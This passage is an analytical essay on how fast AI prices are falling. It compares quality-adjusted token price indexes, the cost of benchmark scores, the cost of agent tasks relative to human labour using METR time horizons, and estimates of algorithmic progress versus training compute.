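The simplest index follows each model's own price from month to month. On this measure, the natural logarithm of the price per token fell by 0.07 a year. This means the price fell each year by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07, which is a drop of about 7%.

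This index misses most of what customers gain from new models. Suppose a model costs $10 all year, and in June an equally good rival goes on sale for $4. Neither model's price changes, so the index records no fall, although anyone who switches saves 60%.

Zhu's main index therefore holds quality constant. Economists have long done this for computers, using what they call a hedonic index. The first step is to estimate each model's capability from all its benchmark scores:

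logit(score) = a × (capability − d) + error

Here d is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The second step compares prices among models of different capability:

log(price) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

β measures how much more a better model costs, and the month effects show how prices move for a model of fixed capability. Zhu re-estimates the equation over successive 13-month windows, because the premium for capability changes over time.

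With quality held constant, the log price fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), which is a factor of about 1.7 a year (1.1 to 2.4). The average list price rose by 0.07 a year in log terms, but the models on sale also became more capable. At the market premium for capability, that improvement was worth 0.58 a year in log terms, so the quality-adjusted price fell by 0.58 − 0.07 = 0.51.

Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when the models entering the data included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and two small versions of GPT-5. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026, although the interval allows for a modest fall or rise.

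Adding one month of data also changes the estimate a lot. An earlier version of the study included August 2026 and found a fall of 0.73 a year, or 2.1-fold. But Zhu had taken August's prices from live pages instead of archived ones, and the models priced in both July and August showed a median change of zero. The November version leaves August out of the main result.

### Dropping the suspect benchmarks

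Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. The model can then score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones on the capability scale. Zhu tested whether a benchmark works differently for models from different years, after allowing for their overall capability. Six of the nine benchmarks that could be tested did. Contamination could cause this, but so could other differences between models from different years.

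Zhu then recalculated the index without those six. The study handles uncertainty about capability in three ways, and the yearly fall shrinks under all of them:

| How the study treats errors in capability | All ten benchmarks | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draws many plausible values for each model (main method) | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Adjusts uncertain estimates toward the typical model | 2.1-fold | 1.4-fold |
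| Treats the estimates as exact | 2.4-fold | 1.5-fold |

Without the six benchmarks, the main method's interval for the yearly change in quality-adjusted prices runs from a 19% rise to a 2.2-fold fall, so the data no longer establish that these prices fell.

The two scales rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the distances between models differ enough to change the apparent price of a unit of capability. When Zhu treats the estimates as exact, a model one standard deviation more capable is about 2.7 times as expensive with all ten benchmarks but only 1.6 times as expensive without the six. The models on sale improved by nearly the same amount on both scales, so that improvement is worth less on the second. A leaderboard can therefore rank models reliably and still be a poor basis for a price index.

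Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, using the number of tokens each model needs. The data can't establish whether this price rose or fell. Three versions of the index give different directions, with intervals running from a fourfold yearly fall to a nearly sixfold yearly rise. Artificial Analysis had measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the earlier version of the study. The study is therefore no evidence that the price of a completed task has stopped falling.

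### From 1.7-fold to 13-fold

These are the main estimates, from the slowest to the fastest:

| What the estimate follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Token price of the same models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |
| Token price across the market, with quality held constant | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Cost of 27% on FrontierMath, from two models | April to December 2025 | about 5-fold |
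| Cost of a benchmark score, among the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Lowest cost per question for a given score | since 2023 | 13-fold |
| Lowest cost per coding task for a given score on WeirdML | July 2023 to August 2025 | 33- to 146-fold |
| Lowest token price for a given score | November 2021 to February 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |

Roodman follows the cheapest model that reaches a score, while Zhu averages over the whole market, including old models that still sell at their launch price and that a sensible new customer would ignore. This difference explains only a small part of the gap between 1.7 and 13. When Zhu tracked the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability, it fell only 1.6-fold a year above the median level of January 2025. Above the top-quarter level, it fell 2.3-fold, though uncertainty about capability allows anything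 from 1.2 to 4.3.

The difference between measuring price per token and per question probably matters more. If the token price falls 2.3-fold a year, the number of tokens per question would have to fall 5.6-fold a year for the price of a question to fall 13-fold. In Denain's example, it fell 8.6-fold in eight months. That example compares only two models, one at high effort and the other at low effort, but Roodman's search is designed to find such savings, which a list of token prices can't show.

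The choice of models also has a large effect within Zhu's own data. For 56 models with usage records from OpenRouter in 2025, quality-adjusted token prices fell sevenfold. When Zhu gave more weight to the models that customers used most, prices fell 21-fold, with an interval of about 5 to 58. This subset is small and covers only 2025, the one year in which the main index fell. But customers who moved to popular new models may have seen prices fall about as fast as Roodman found. Among open-weight models, *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* finds smaller and more uniform falls than in the market as a whole.

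Differences in timing add to the gap. Roodman's average includes scores that models had only recently reached, and prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached. Zhu's capability levels are fixed at those of January 2025, when several models had already passed them, and the data end in July 2026, around the time of the sharp drop on FrontierMath. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* finds an even faster decline over a single recent year. By Artificial Analysis' cost per task, a given level of performance cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier. Artificial Analysis' tests include agentic work, which suggests that the fast decline isn't limited to exam questions.

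The rate that applies depends on what the customer does. Denain imagines a job that costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. After two years, the job would cost $500 if prices fell tenfold a year, about $300 at Roodman's 13-fold rate, and about $18,000 at Zhu's market-wide rate of 1.7-fold. A customer who kept using the same model would pay about $43,000. Ord's worry about lasting costs is much stronger at $18,000 or $43,000 than at $500 or $300, but the two lower prices apply only if a cheap model with the right benchmark score can do the job.

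### Whether the cheap match is a real match

That assumption is weakest for heavily distilled models, which Denain notes tend to do better on benchmarks than their general ability would suggest. Suppose the model that costs $0.0004 a question matches the older one on GPQA Diamond but not on real work, and the cheapest model that matches it on real work costs five times as much. The real fall in price would then be 145-fold instead of 725-fold, or about 28-fold a year instead of 80-fold.

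Tracking only the cheapest model that reaches a score makes the estimate more vulnerable to misleading scores. If 50 cheap models take a test, the cheapest one that passes may have done so through luck, contamination or training aimed at the test. Averaging over many models lets some of these errors cancel out. However, an error of constant size affects the trend only once. If doing real work at the level a cheap model's score implies always takes a model five times as expensive, the first measured price drop is too large, but later ones are accurate. The estimated yearly rate stays too high only if scores become more misleading over time.

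Roodman's results by type of task give a rough check on how much training aimed at the tests contributes to falling prices. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics, where developers have put much effort into training models, and 7- to 10-fold for chess puzzles and similar games, where they have presumably put less. Training aimed at the tests might explain the difference, but so might real improvement in mathematics. Even the slower decline is about as fast as the MIT estimate.

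Benchmark prices also leave out the cost of using the answers. A reader named Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, objects that completed work also requires retries, supporting software and a person who approves the result. Mira expects the full price to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Suppose a person spends $2 worth of time checking each answer, and 75% of answers are right. Each accepted answer then takes 1.33 attempts on average:

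at 30 cents per attempt: ($0.30 + $2) ÷ 0.75 = $3.07
at $0.0004 per attempt: ($0.0004 + $2) ÷ 0.75 = $2.67

The model is 725 times cheaper, but the work costs only 13% less. To save much more, the customer would need a model that is right more often or answers that are easier to check. The objection is weaker in programming, where automatic tests can reject many wrong answers at almost no cost.

There is little direct evidence of how well models do real work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a test of six models on tasks from its staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete at an 80% success rate with the corresponding figures for work inside OpenAI and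 Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

Both findings suggest that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work, but they concern leading models. If the scores of older leading models and their cheap replacements overstate their abilities to the same degree, the price comparison still holds. Testing this would require giving an older leading model and its cheap replacement the same real jobs and counting how many results the client accepts.

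The nearest thing to such a comparison comes from Chatbot Arena, one of the six benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 data. Its users enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. There is no fixed list of questions, so developers can't train a model on the answers in advance. In October 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, at 7 cents per million tokens, had a higher rating than the original GPT-4, which had cost $37.50. The fitted price of matching GPT-4 fell almost 80-fold a year, about twice as fast as on GPQA Diamond. People therefore preferred the cheaper model's answers in short conversations. But voters may reward a pleasant style, and a vote on a single reply is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a long piece of work.

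## What long agent tasks cost compared with human labour

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of whether a model can finish long tasks. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

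METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times to get each task's length, t. (For some tasks it has only an estimate.) Each model then makes six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

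Here h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of tasks as long as its horizon, 33% of tasks twice as long and 20% of tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, and the agent usually finishes it several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average, and the odds differ from task to task. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who paid for retries would gain nothing on the tasks where the agent always fails.

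This calculation leaves out the cost of running the model. METR wants to measure the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until extra tokens stop helping. The chart of rising horizons would look the same whether the cost of each task had stayed flat or grown a thousandfold.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) argued that almost nobody was asking whether agents' costs were rising along with their capabilities. Ord estimates that since GPT-2 came out in 2019, models have grown 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generate per task has grown about 100,000-fold. Together these would multiply the computing per task by 400 million, while the length of the tasks models can complete has grown only several thousandfold, from a few seconds to a few hours. Better chips and methods have offset part of the difference, but probably not all of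 it. However, GPT-2 cost almost nothing to run, so even a very large rise since then need not make today's agents expensive.

### Hourly cost and the cost ratio

Ord's measure is the hourly cost, where the hours are those a person would need:

hourly cost = cost of a task at the model's horizon ÷ time a person takes to do it

Dividing by the person's wage gives the cost ratio:

cost ratio = cost of the AI's attempt ÷ cost of paying a person for the same task

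An agent that spends $6 on a two-hour task has an hourly cost of $3. If a person charges $120 an hour, the cost ratio is 2.5%. With wages constant,

growth in cost ratio = growth in cost per task ÷ growth in horizon

A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the cost per task grew at the same rate, the ratio of agent cost to human cost would stay the same. If the cost per task grew tenfold a year instead, that ratio would triple each year. Ord compares the best agents in that case to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible rather than what is practical.

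A single cost ratio can mislead, however. METR uses the inverse ratio, the human's cost divided by the agent's, and points out that it is the same at every score only if the two cost curves differ by a constant factor. In METR's data they don't, because agents improve quickly with the first few dollars and slowly after that, so the ratio depends on the score at which the costs are compared.

### Ord's reading of METR's cost curves

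Ord asked METR how much it had spent on each model. METR replied that the totals wouldn't help, because it often kept agents running long after they had stopped improving. So Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart plots the horizon each model reaches against the money spent on tokens. Both axes are logarithmic, so every line of constant hourly cost has a slope of 1. For each model, Ord drew the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches the model's curve.

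The point where they touch, which Ord calls the sweet spot, is where the model's hourly cost is lowest. The horizon grows faster than the cost until that point and more slowly afterwards. Ord's saturation point comes later, where the slope has fallen to a tenth, so that a 10% increase in cost lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost further along the curve |
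|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human engineer | $120 | about the same at any length |

By these figures, o3 would cost $525 for a task that an engineer does for $180, and it would fail half the time. GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, a 25-fold increase for a task 2.7 times as long.

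Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and saturation points. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and inferred that real use of agents would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

Ord also listed several weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some models didn't submit an answer until they had almost run out of budget, so their curves look flat and then jump at the end.

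The biggest problem is that METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from o1's. o1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5. If METR used o1's prices unchanged, the true cost of GPT-5 could be as little as $10 an hour instead of $120. Ord suspected such an error and warned against relying on the finding that some agents cost more than people. The error would also weaken the trend, because OpenAI's models had both long horizons and high estimated costs.

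A later METR chart counts tokens instead of dollars, which avoids the price problem. The gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller there, but models with longer horizons still use more tokens. This is a weaker result, since longer tasks should be expected to take more tokens.

### Larger tasks and larger shares

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, builds an objection on this point. Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a model's bill can grow because it takes on larger tasks or because it uses more compute relative to what a person would cost. Only the second, in Greenblatt's view, deserves the name inference scaling. With an engineer at $120 an hour, the difference looks like this:

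| | Human time | Human cost | AI cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $120 | $3 | 2.5% |
| New model, larger task | 8 hours | $960 | $24 | 2.5% |
| New model, same task, larger share | 1 hour | $120 | $60 | 50% |
| New model, larger task and larger share | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

In the last row, the bill is 160 times the old model's. The longer task accounts for a factor of 8 and the larger share for a factor of 20.

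A rise in the agent's cost relative to human labour matters more for forecasts because it has a limit. A cost ratio of 2.5% can double five times, to 80%, and the next doubling makes the agent more expensive than the person. Bills that grow only because tasks get longer have no such limit, since the cost of human labour rises at the same rate.

Larger tasks don't explain every increase in cost. Setting a record on GPQA Diamond has become more expensive even though its questions have stayed the same. Part of that increase may be because newer record-holders also solve the benchmark's harder questions.

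Greenblatt expects each model's cost to rise roughly in line with task length up to some point, after which extra compute helps much less. A better model would move that point to longer tasks. Greenblatt illustrated this with invented data and said only that most of the progress in 2025 probably followed this pattern. One likely exception was the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using much more compute relative to human cost.

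Ord replied in the comments that the early part of METR's curves was even better than Greenblatt supposed, since for some models the horizon seemed to grow as the fifth power of the money spent. But Ord noted that the curves for o1, o3 and GPT-5 crossed, so the newer model wasn't always cheaper at a given horizon. Even when a new model beat the old one at every budget, its sweet spot could have a higher hourly cost.

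The steep early growth may partly reflect the choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. A small gain in ability, or a few more tokens, could therefore extend the tasks a model can complete through most of this 15-fold range of lengths. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

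Greenblatt's most important reply was that METR's curves show what an agent had achieved when its money ran out, not what it could have achieved if it had planned for a small budget, so they aren't cost-performance frontiers. An agent that expects to spend $100 may spend the first $10 reading the code, and would score zero if stopped there. Ord accepted this point. METR's July note similarly says that a single long run and several runs with different budgets are comparable only if the agent's expectations about the budget don't affect how it works.

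### What successful runs cost

An analyst replied to Ord in 2026 with a different method, using METR's published data on individual runs. The analyst estimated the cost of each run and divided it by the human cost of the task. For each model, the analyst then took the median of this ratio across completed tasks whose length was close to the model's horizon.

For the leading models at the time, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost was about 3%. At that ratio, a two-hour task that costs $240 with an engineer would cost about $7 with an agent. The ratio didn't trend upward as models' time horizons rose from minutes to hours. Among successful runs, it didn't rise with task length either, although the long tasks that models succeed on are probably the cheaper ones.

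Much of the disagreement with Ord comes from how the horizon responds to a spending limit. Suppose an agent completes 1.6-hour tasks for $1.30 and some 4-hour tasks for $10. METR's curve uses results from tasks of every length, so successes on 4-hour tasks raise the estimated horizon, perhaps to 1.6 hours. Those successes require a limit of at least $10 per task. Ord's method divides this $10 by the 1.6-hour horizon and gets $6.25 an hour. But the 4-hour tasks cost only $2.50 an hour, and the 1.6-hour tasks cost about 81 cents an hour.

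The invented numbers are close to real ones. GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but needed a spending limit of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range. Across models, the analyst estimated that Ord's method overstated the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64. Because the error varies so much between models, it could also create a false trend or hide a real one.

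This criticism seems right but incomplete. A limit is the most a customer might pay, and most successful runs stop well before it. Ord's analysis also used fewer and older models. Ord commented on a draft of the reply.

The reply also tests whether progress depends on rising spending. It sets a limit at some fraction of human cost and defines the affordable horizon as the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a successful run stays within the limit ≥ 50%

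If an agent completes two-hour tasks 60% of the time and 90% of those successes are cheap enough, then 54% of its attempts meet both conditions, so two hours counts as affordable. The analyst tried limits from 1/4 down to 1/32 of human cost. For models since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under these limits, about the same rate as with no limit.

The tightest limit, 3.1%, is close to the typical cost ratio, so it excludes many runs. It can shorten the horizon, and it leaves some models off the trend. But the horizon grows about as fast with the limit as without it, which is good evidence that a rising cost ratio didn't cause the growth.

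Spending per task could still have risen under this limit, because the limit is a share of human cost and so grows in dollars with the length of the task. A horizon that doubles every 3.0 to 3.3 months grows 12- to 16-fold a year, and so does the allowed spending on a task at that horizon. The result is therefore compatible with the MIT group's finding that the cost of running record-setting models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. The MIT group examined how much progress remains when spending is constant in dollars, whereas the reply held it constant as a share of wages.

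### Failures, checking and uncertain human times

The 3% figure covers only successful runs. Including failed runs raised the cost ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were expensive. It made little difference for most other models and showed no upward trend.

The failures matter more to the customer, who still needs the work done. Suppose an agent tries a two-hour task at its horizon for $7, an engineer spends 15 minutes checking the result for $30, and the engineer then does the whole task whenever the agent has failed:

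$7 + $30 + (50% × $240) = $157

The customer saves about a third of the $240 and would save only $7 more if the agent were free, so reliability matters much more than the price of tokens at the horizon. On tasks a quarter as long, the agent would succeed 80% of the time if β is 1. With the same cost ratio and proportionally less checking, the customer would save almost two thirds.

Agents are less likely to succeed at tasks well beyond their horizon. Ord once modelled agents as having a constant chance of failing in each hour of a task. Under that model, an agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed at a 40-hour task once in 256 attempts. Ord now thinks the failure rate probably falls as the task goes on, and under one version of this, the agent would need only about 11 attempts. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge for the task, 256 attempts would cost nearly eight times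 as much as the person, and 11 would cost a third of the person's fee. But if checking each attempt takes a tenth as long as doing the task, checking 11 attempts would by itself cost more than the person.

The cost estimates are rough too. For most runs, METR's data gives only the total number of tokens, so the analyst multiplied it by the average of the input and output prices on OpenRouter. This assumes that agents read as many tokens as they write, but Fable 5.2 read about a hundred tokens for each one it wrote in its Intelligence Index run. For a job with that ratio and 95% of the input cached, using the average of GPT-6 Astra's two prices would overstate the bill about 15-fold. The errors were presumably much smaller in METR's data, because the analyst's estimates were reasonably close for a few runs whose exact cost METR had recorded.

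Such an error would make agents look more expensive than they are, so the finding that they are cheap would still hold. But it could distort the trend if it affected some models more than others. For example, OpenRouter's price for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was twice Anthropic's own, and overstating an older model's cost makes a later rise harder to see. METR also used different harnesses for different models, though the analyst argues that this would have to change costs severalfold to affect the trend noticeably.

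The human cost is also uncertain. METR says its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project. If a company's own engineer could do a "two-hour" task in one hour, the ratio of agent cost to human cost doubles.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. If the measured human times are all wrong by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 3% cost ratio could be anywhere from 1.3% to 7%. The doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and could affect both the doubling time and any trend in the cost ratio.

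### Work without a pass mark

Most of METR's time-horizon tasks end when the agent meets a fixed standard. Research often has no such end, because someone can always look for a further improvement. For such work, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon in July, defined as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

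METR estimated the cost of human labour on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By then, 82 successive records had made training 33 times faster, according to The Decoder. METR interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers suggested that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 in labour. Most of that time had gone into ideas that failed.

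Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of around $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains came from random variation in training times and disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

By METR's estimate, $3,000 of human labour buys a speedup of 1.2%, and $10,000 buys 4%. The best agents matched people at $3,000 but fell behind before $10,000. Running an agent again wouldn't necessarily help. METR suggests that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so it has little left to find on a second run once it has found those.

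Cheaper tokens would also have made little difference. The agents had constant access to four groups of H100 chips for their experiments, and these chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so even free tokens would have cut the cost of those runs by only 10% to 30%. METR thinks that its harness was inefficient, but that a better one would probably not have raised the maximum speedup.

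The same agent can therefore be very cheap for a task within its ability and more expensive than a person for the next improvement. Greenblatt also allows that, in work that is easy to check, doubling the length of task a model can do might take eight times as much inference, so each doubling would quadruple the model's cost relative to human labour. Ord's worry about saturation is more convincing for this kind of work than for ordinary tasks at the horizon.

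The NanoGPT result depends on one problem and an uncertain estimate of human costs. The Decoder points out that it leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. It also covers only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone.

### Tasks that take a week

Horizons have since grown beyond the range that METR's original tasks could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the test has few very long tasks and that the human times for those are more often guesses. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

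*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided a new update in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length grows about tenfold a year, so the cost per task could also grow tenfold a year without rising relative to the cost of human labour.

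The 3% figure comes from tasks of minutes to hours, and may not hold for a week's work. AISI's round figures for the fewest tokens an agent needs, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one, allow a rough check. With the same mix of tokens and caching as in Fable 5.2's run, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $2 per million tokens:

| Human time | Human cost at $120 an hour | Tokens | Cost on GPT-6 Astra | Cost ratio |
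|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $120 | 1 million | $2 | 2% |
| 40 hours | $4,800 | 1 billion | $2,050 | 43% |

The first row is close to the 3% that the analyst found. In the second row, the agent's cost is a thousand times higher. A factor of 40 comes from the longer task, and a factor of about 25 comes from the agent costing a larger share of what a human would. That rising share is the pattern Ord warned about.

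But "billions" is only an order of magnitude, and AISI's figures come from older agents that may have needed more tokens than Astra does. If Astra needed a tenth as many, the cost ratio for a week's work would be about 4%, and Greenblatt would be right. If it needed three billion, the agent would cost more than the engineer. To show which is closer, METR would need to publish the number of tokens of each type, the cost of experiments and the outcome for every run on its week-long tasks.

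## How much comes from training compute and how much from better algorithms

A developer can also improve a model before anyone pays to run it, either by using more compute in training or by using the same compute better. Researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of operations in the training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods have cut the operations needed to train an equally good model since some reference year. Effective compute is the product of the two. If a developer uses four times as much physical compute as last year and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute grows 12-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute accounts for 56% of that growth and the better methods for 44%. If the developer couldn't get more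 chips but its methods kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow threefold a year, and a 12-fold gain would take about 27 months.

A developer can count the operations in a training run, but nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Analysts usually estimate it as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left over after counting labour and capital. If analysts fail to count some spending, they therefore attribute the gains from it to better algorithms.

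### The estimate for 2012 to 2023

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate. They gathered 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well each predicted text from two standard collections. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) to its size and training data:

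loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. To represent better methods, the formula multiplies N and D by factors that grow exponentially with time, so each weight and each token counts for more every year. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the product of the two factors gives the saving in compute.

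*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) tested about 90 versions of a formula for predicting loss and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, with a range of 1.8- to 6.3-fold. Progress was slower in image recognition, where *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 15 months.

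The trend in algorithmic efficiency for language models, extended over 2014 to 2023, amounts to a 22,000-fold gain. Physical compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, so it accounted for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues also compared pairs of models directly, using Shapley values to divide each improvement among its causes. Larger models and more data accounted for 59% of the gain between a 2012 model and a 2016 one, and 93% between an early transformer (the design behind today's language models) and GPT-3. Across all the pairs, they estimated that compute contributed 60% to 95% of the gain.

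Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data shows a compute saving close to 22,000-fold. Developers also tended to introduce better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate with a regression. The estimate covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reinforcement learning and the other methods that produced reasoning models.

### Gains that grow with scale

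Hans Gundlach, who led the MIT price study, also tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the individual reductions predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the innovations together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding rough estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brings the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain.

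Comparing models of different sizes revealed most of the missing gain. LSTMs, the leading design before 2017, needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives transformers a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text, also matters more in larger runs. It multiplies the gain by 3.7, and all other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of that total.

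The definition of effective compute multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, but the two are hard to separate when efficiency itself depends on compute. Suppose a new method is ten times as efficient as the old one in small training runs, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A developer adopts it for small runs, then makes its runs 1,000 times larger over the next five years without inventing anything else. The advantage over the old method grows from 10-fold to 80-fold. A study that uses the old method as its reference would record eightfold algorithmic progress in those years, although only the spending changed. The same kind of interaction made it impossible to divide a gain cleanly between a better model and longer reasoning.

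Whether algorithms appear to improve at all can depend on the architecture they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but shows no improvement compared with ordinary transformers, over which it has a constant twofold advantage. For someone with a small training budget, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law implies.

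The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million weights, so the 352-fold figure depends on extending two trend lines far beyond the data. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is off by 25% in either direction. But few people have tried to scale up LSTMs, and a better-tuned one might have narrowed the gap. The experiments also only cover methods up to 2023, before most of the work on reasoning.

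### What 809 models show about the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used real models instead of small experiments. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 non-reasoning models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted

logit(score) = a + b × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

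The period effect measures gains from methods that spread through the whole field, while the developer effect measures gains from what one company does better than others. Dividing either effect by b converts it into compute, in powers of ten. For example, b is 0.79 and the effect of the latest period is 0.69, so shared progress between early 2023 and late 2024 was equivalent to 0.88 powers of ten, or 7.5 times as much compute.

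They then compared Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last. They also compared the first model to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro with the smallest one from a major developer that could do so later. The table gives each contribution in log-odds, the units of the equation:

| Source of the change | Best model (30% to 85%) | Smallest model above 15% |
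|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would predict a larger improvement than actually occurred. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute accounts for 80% to 90% of frontier performance.

That range looks too precise. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10^27 operations. If the true figure was a tenth of that, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the remainder would rise from −1.3 to −0.5. The large negative remainder is a reason to doubt the estimate, since overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would produce one. Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without such estimates and still found compute to be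 the main factor.

The result also depends on which models go into the regression. The study reports the coefficients for several groups, and applying its own conversion to each of them gives very different rates of shared progress:

| Models | Number | Effect of tenfold compute | Shared progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
| Major developers, smaller half | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
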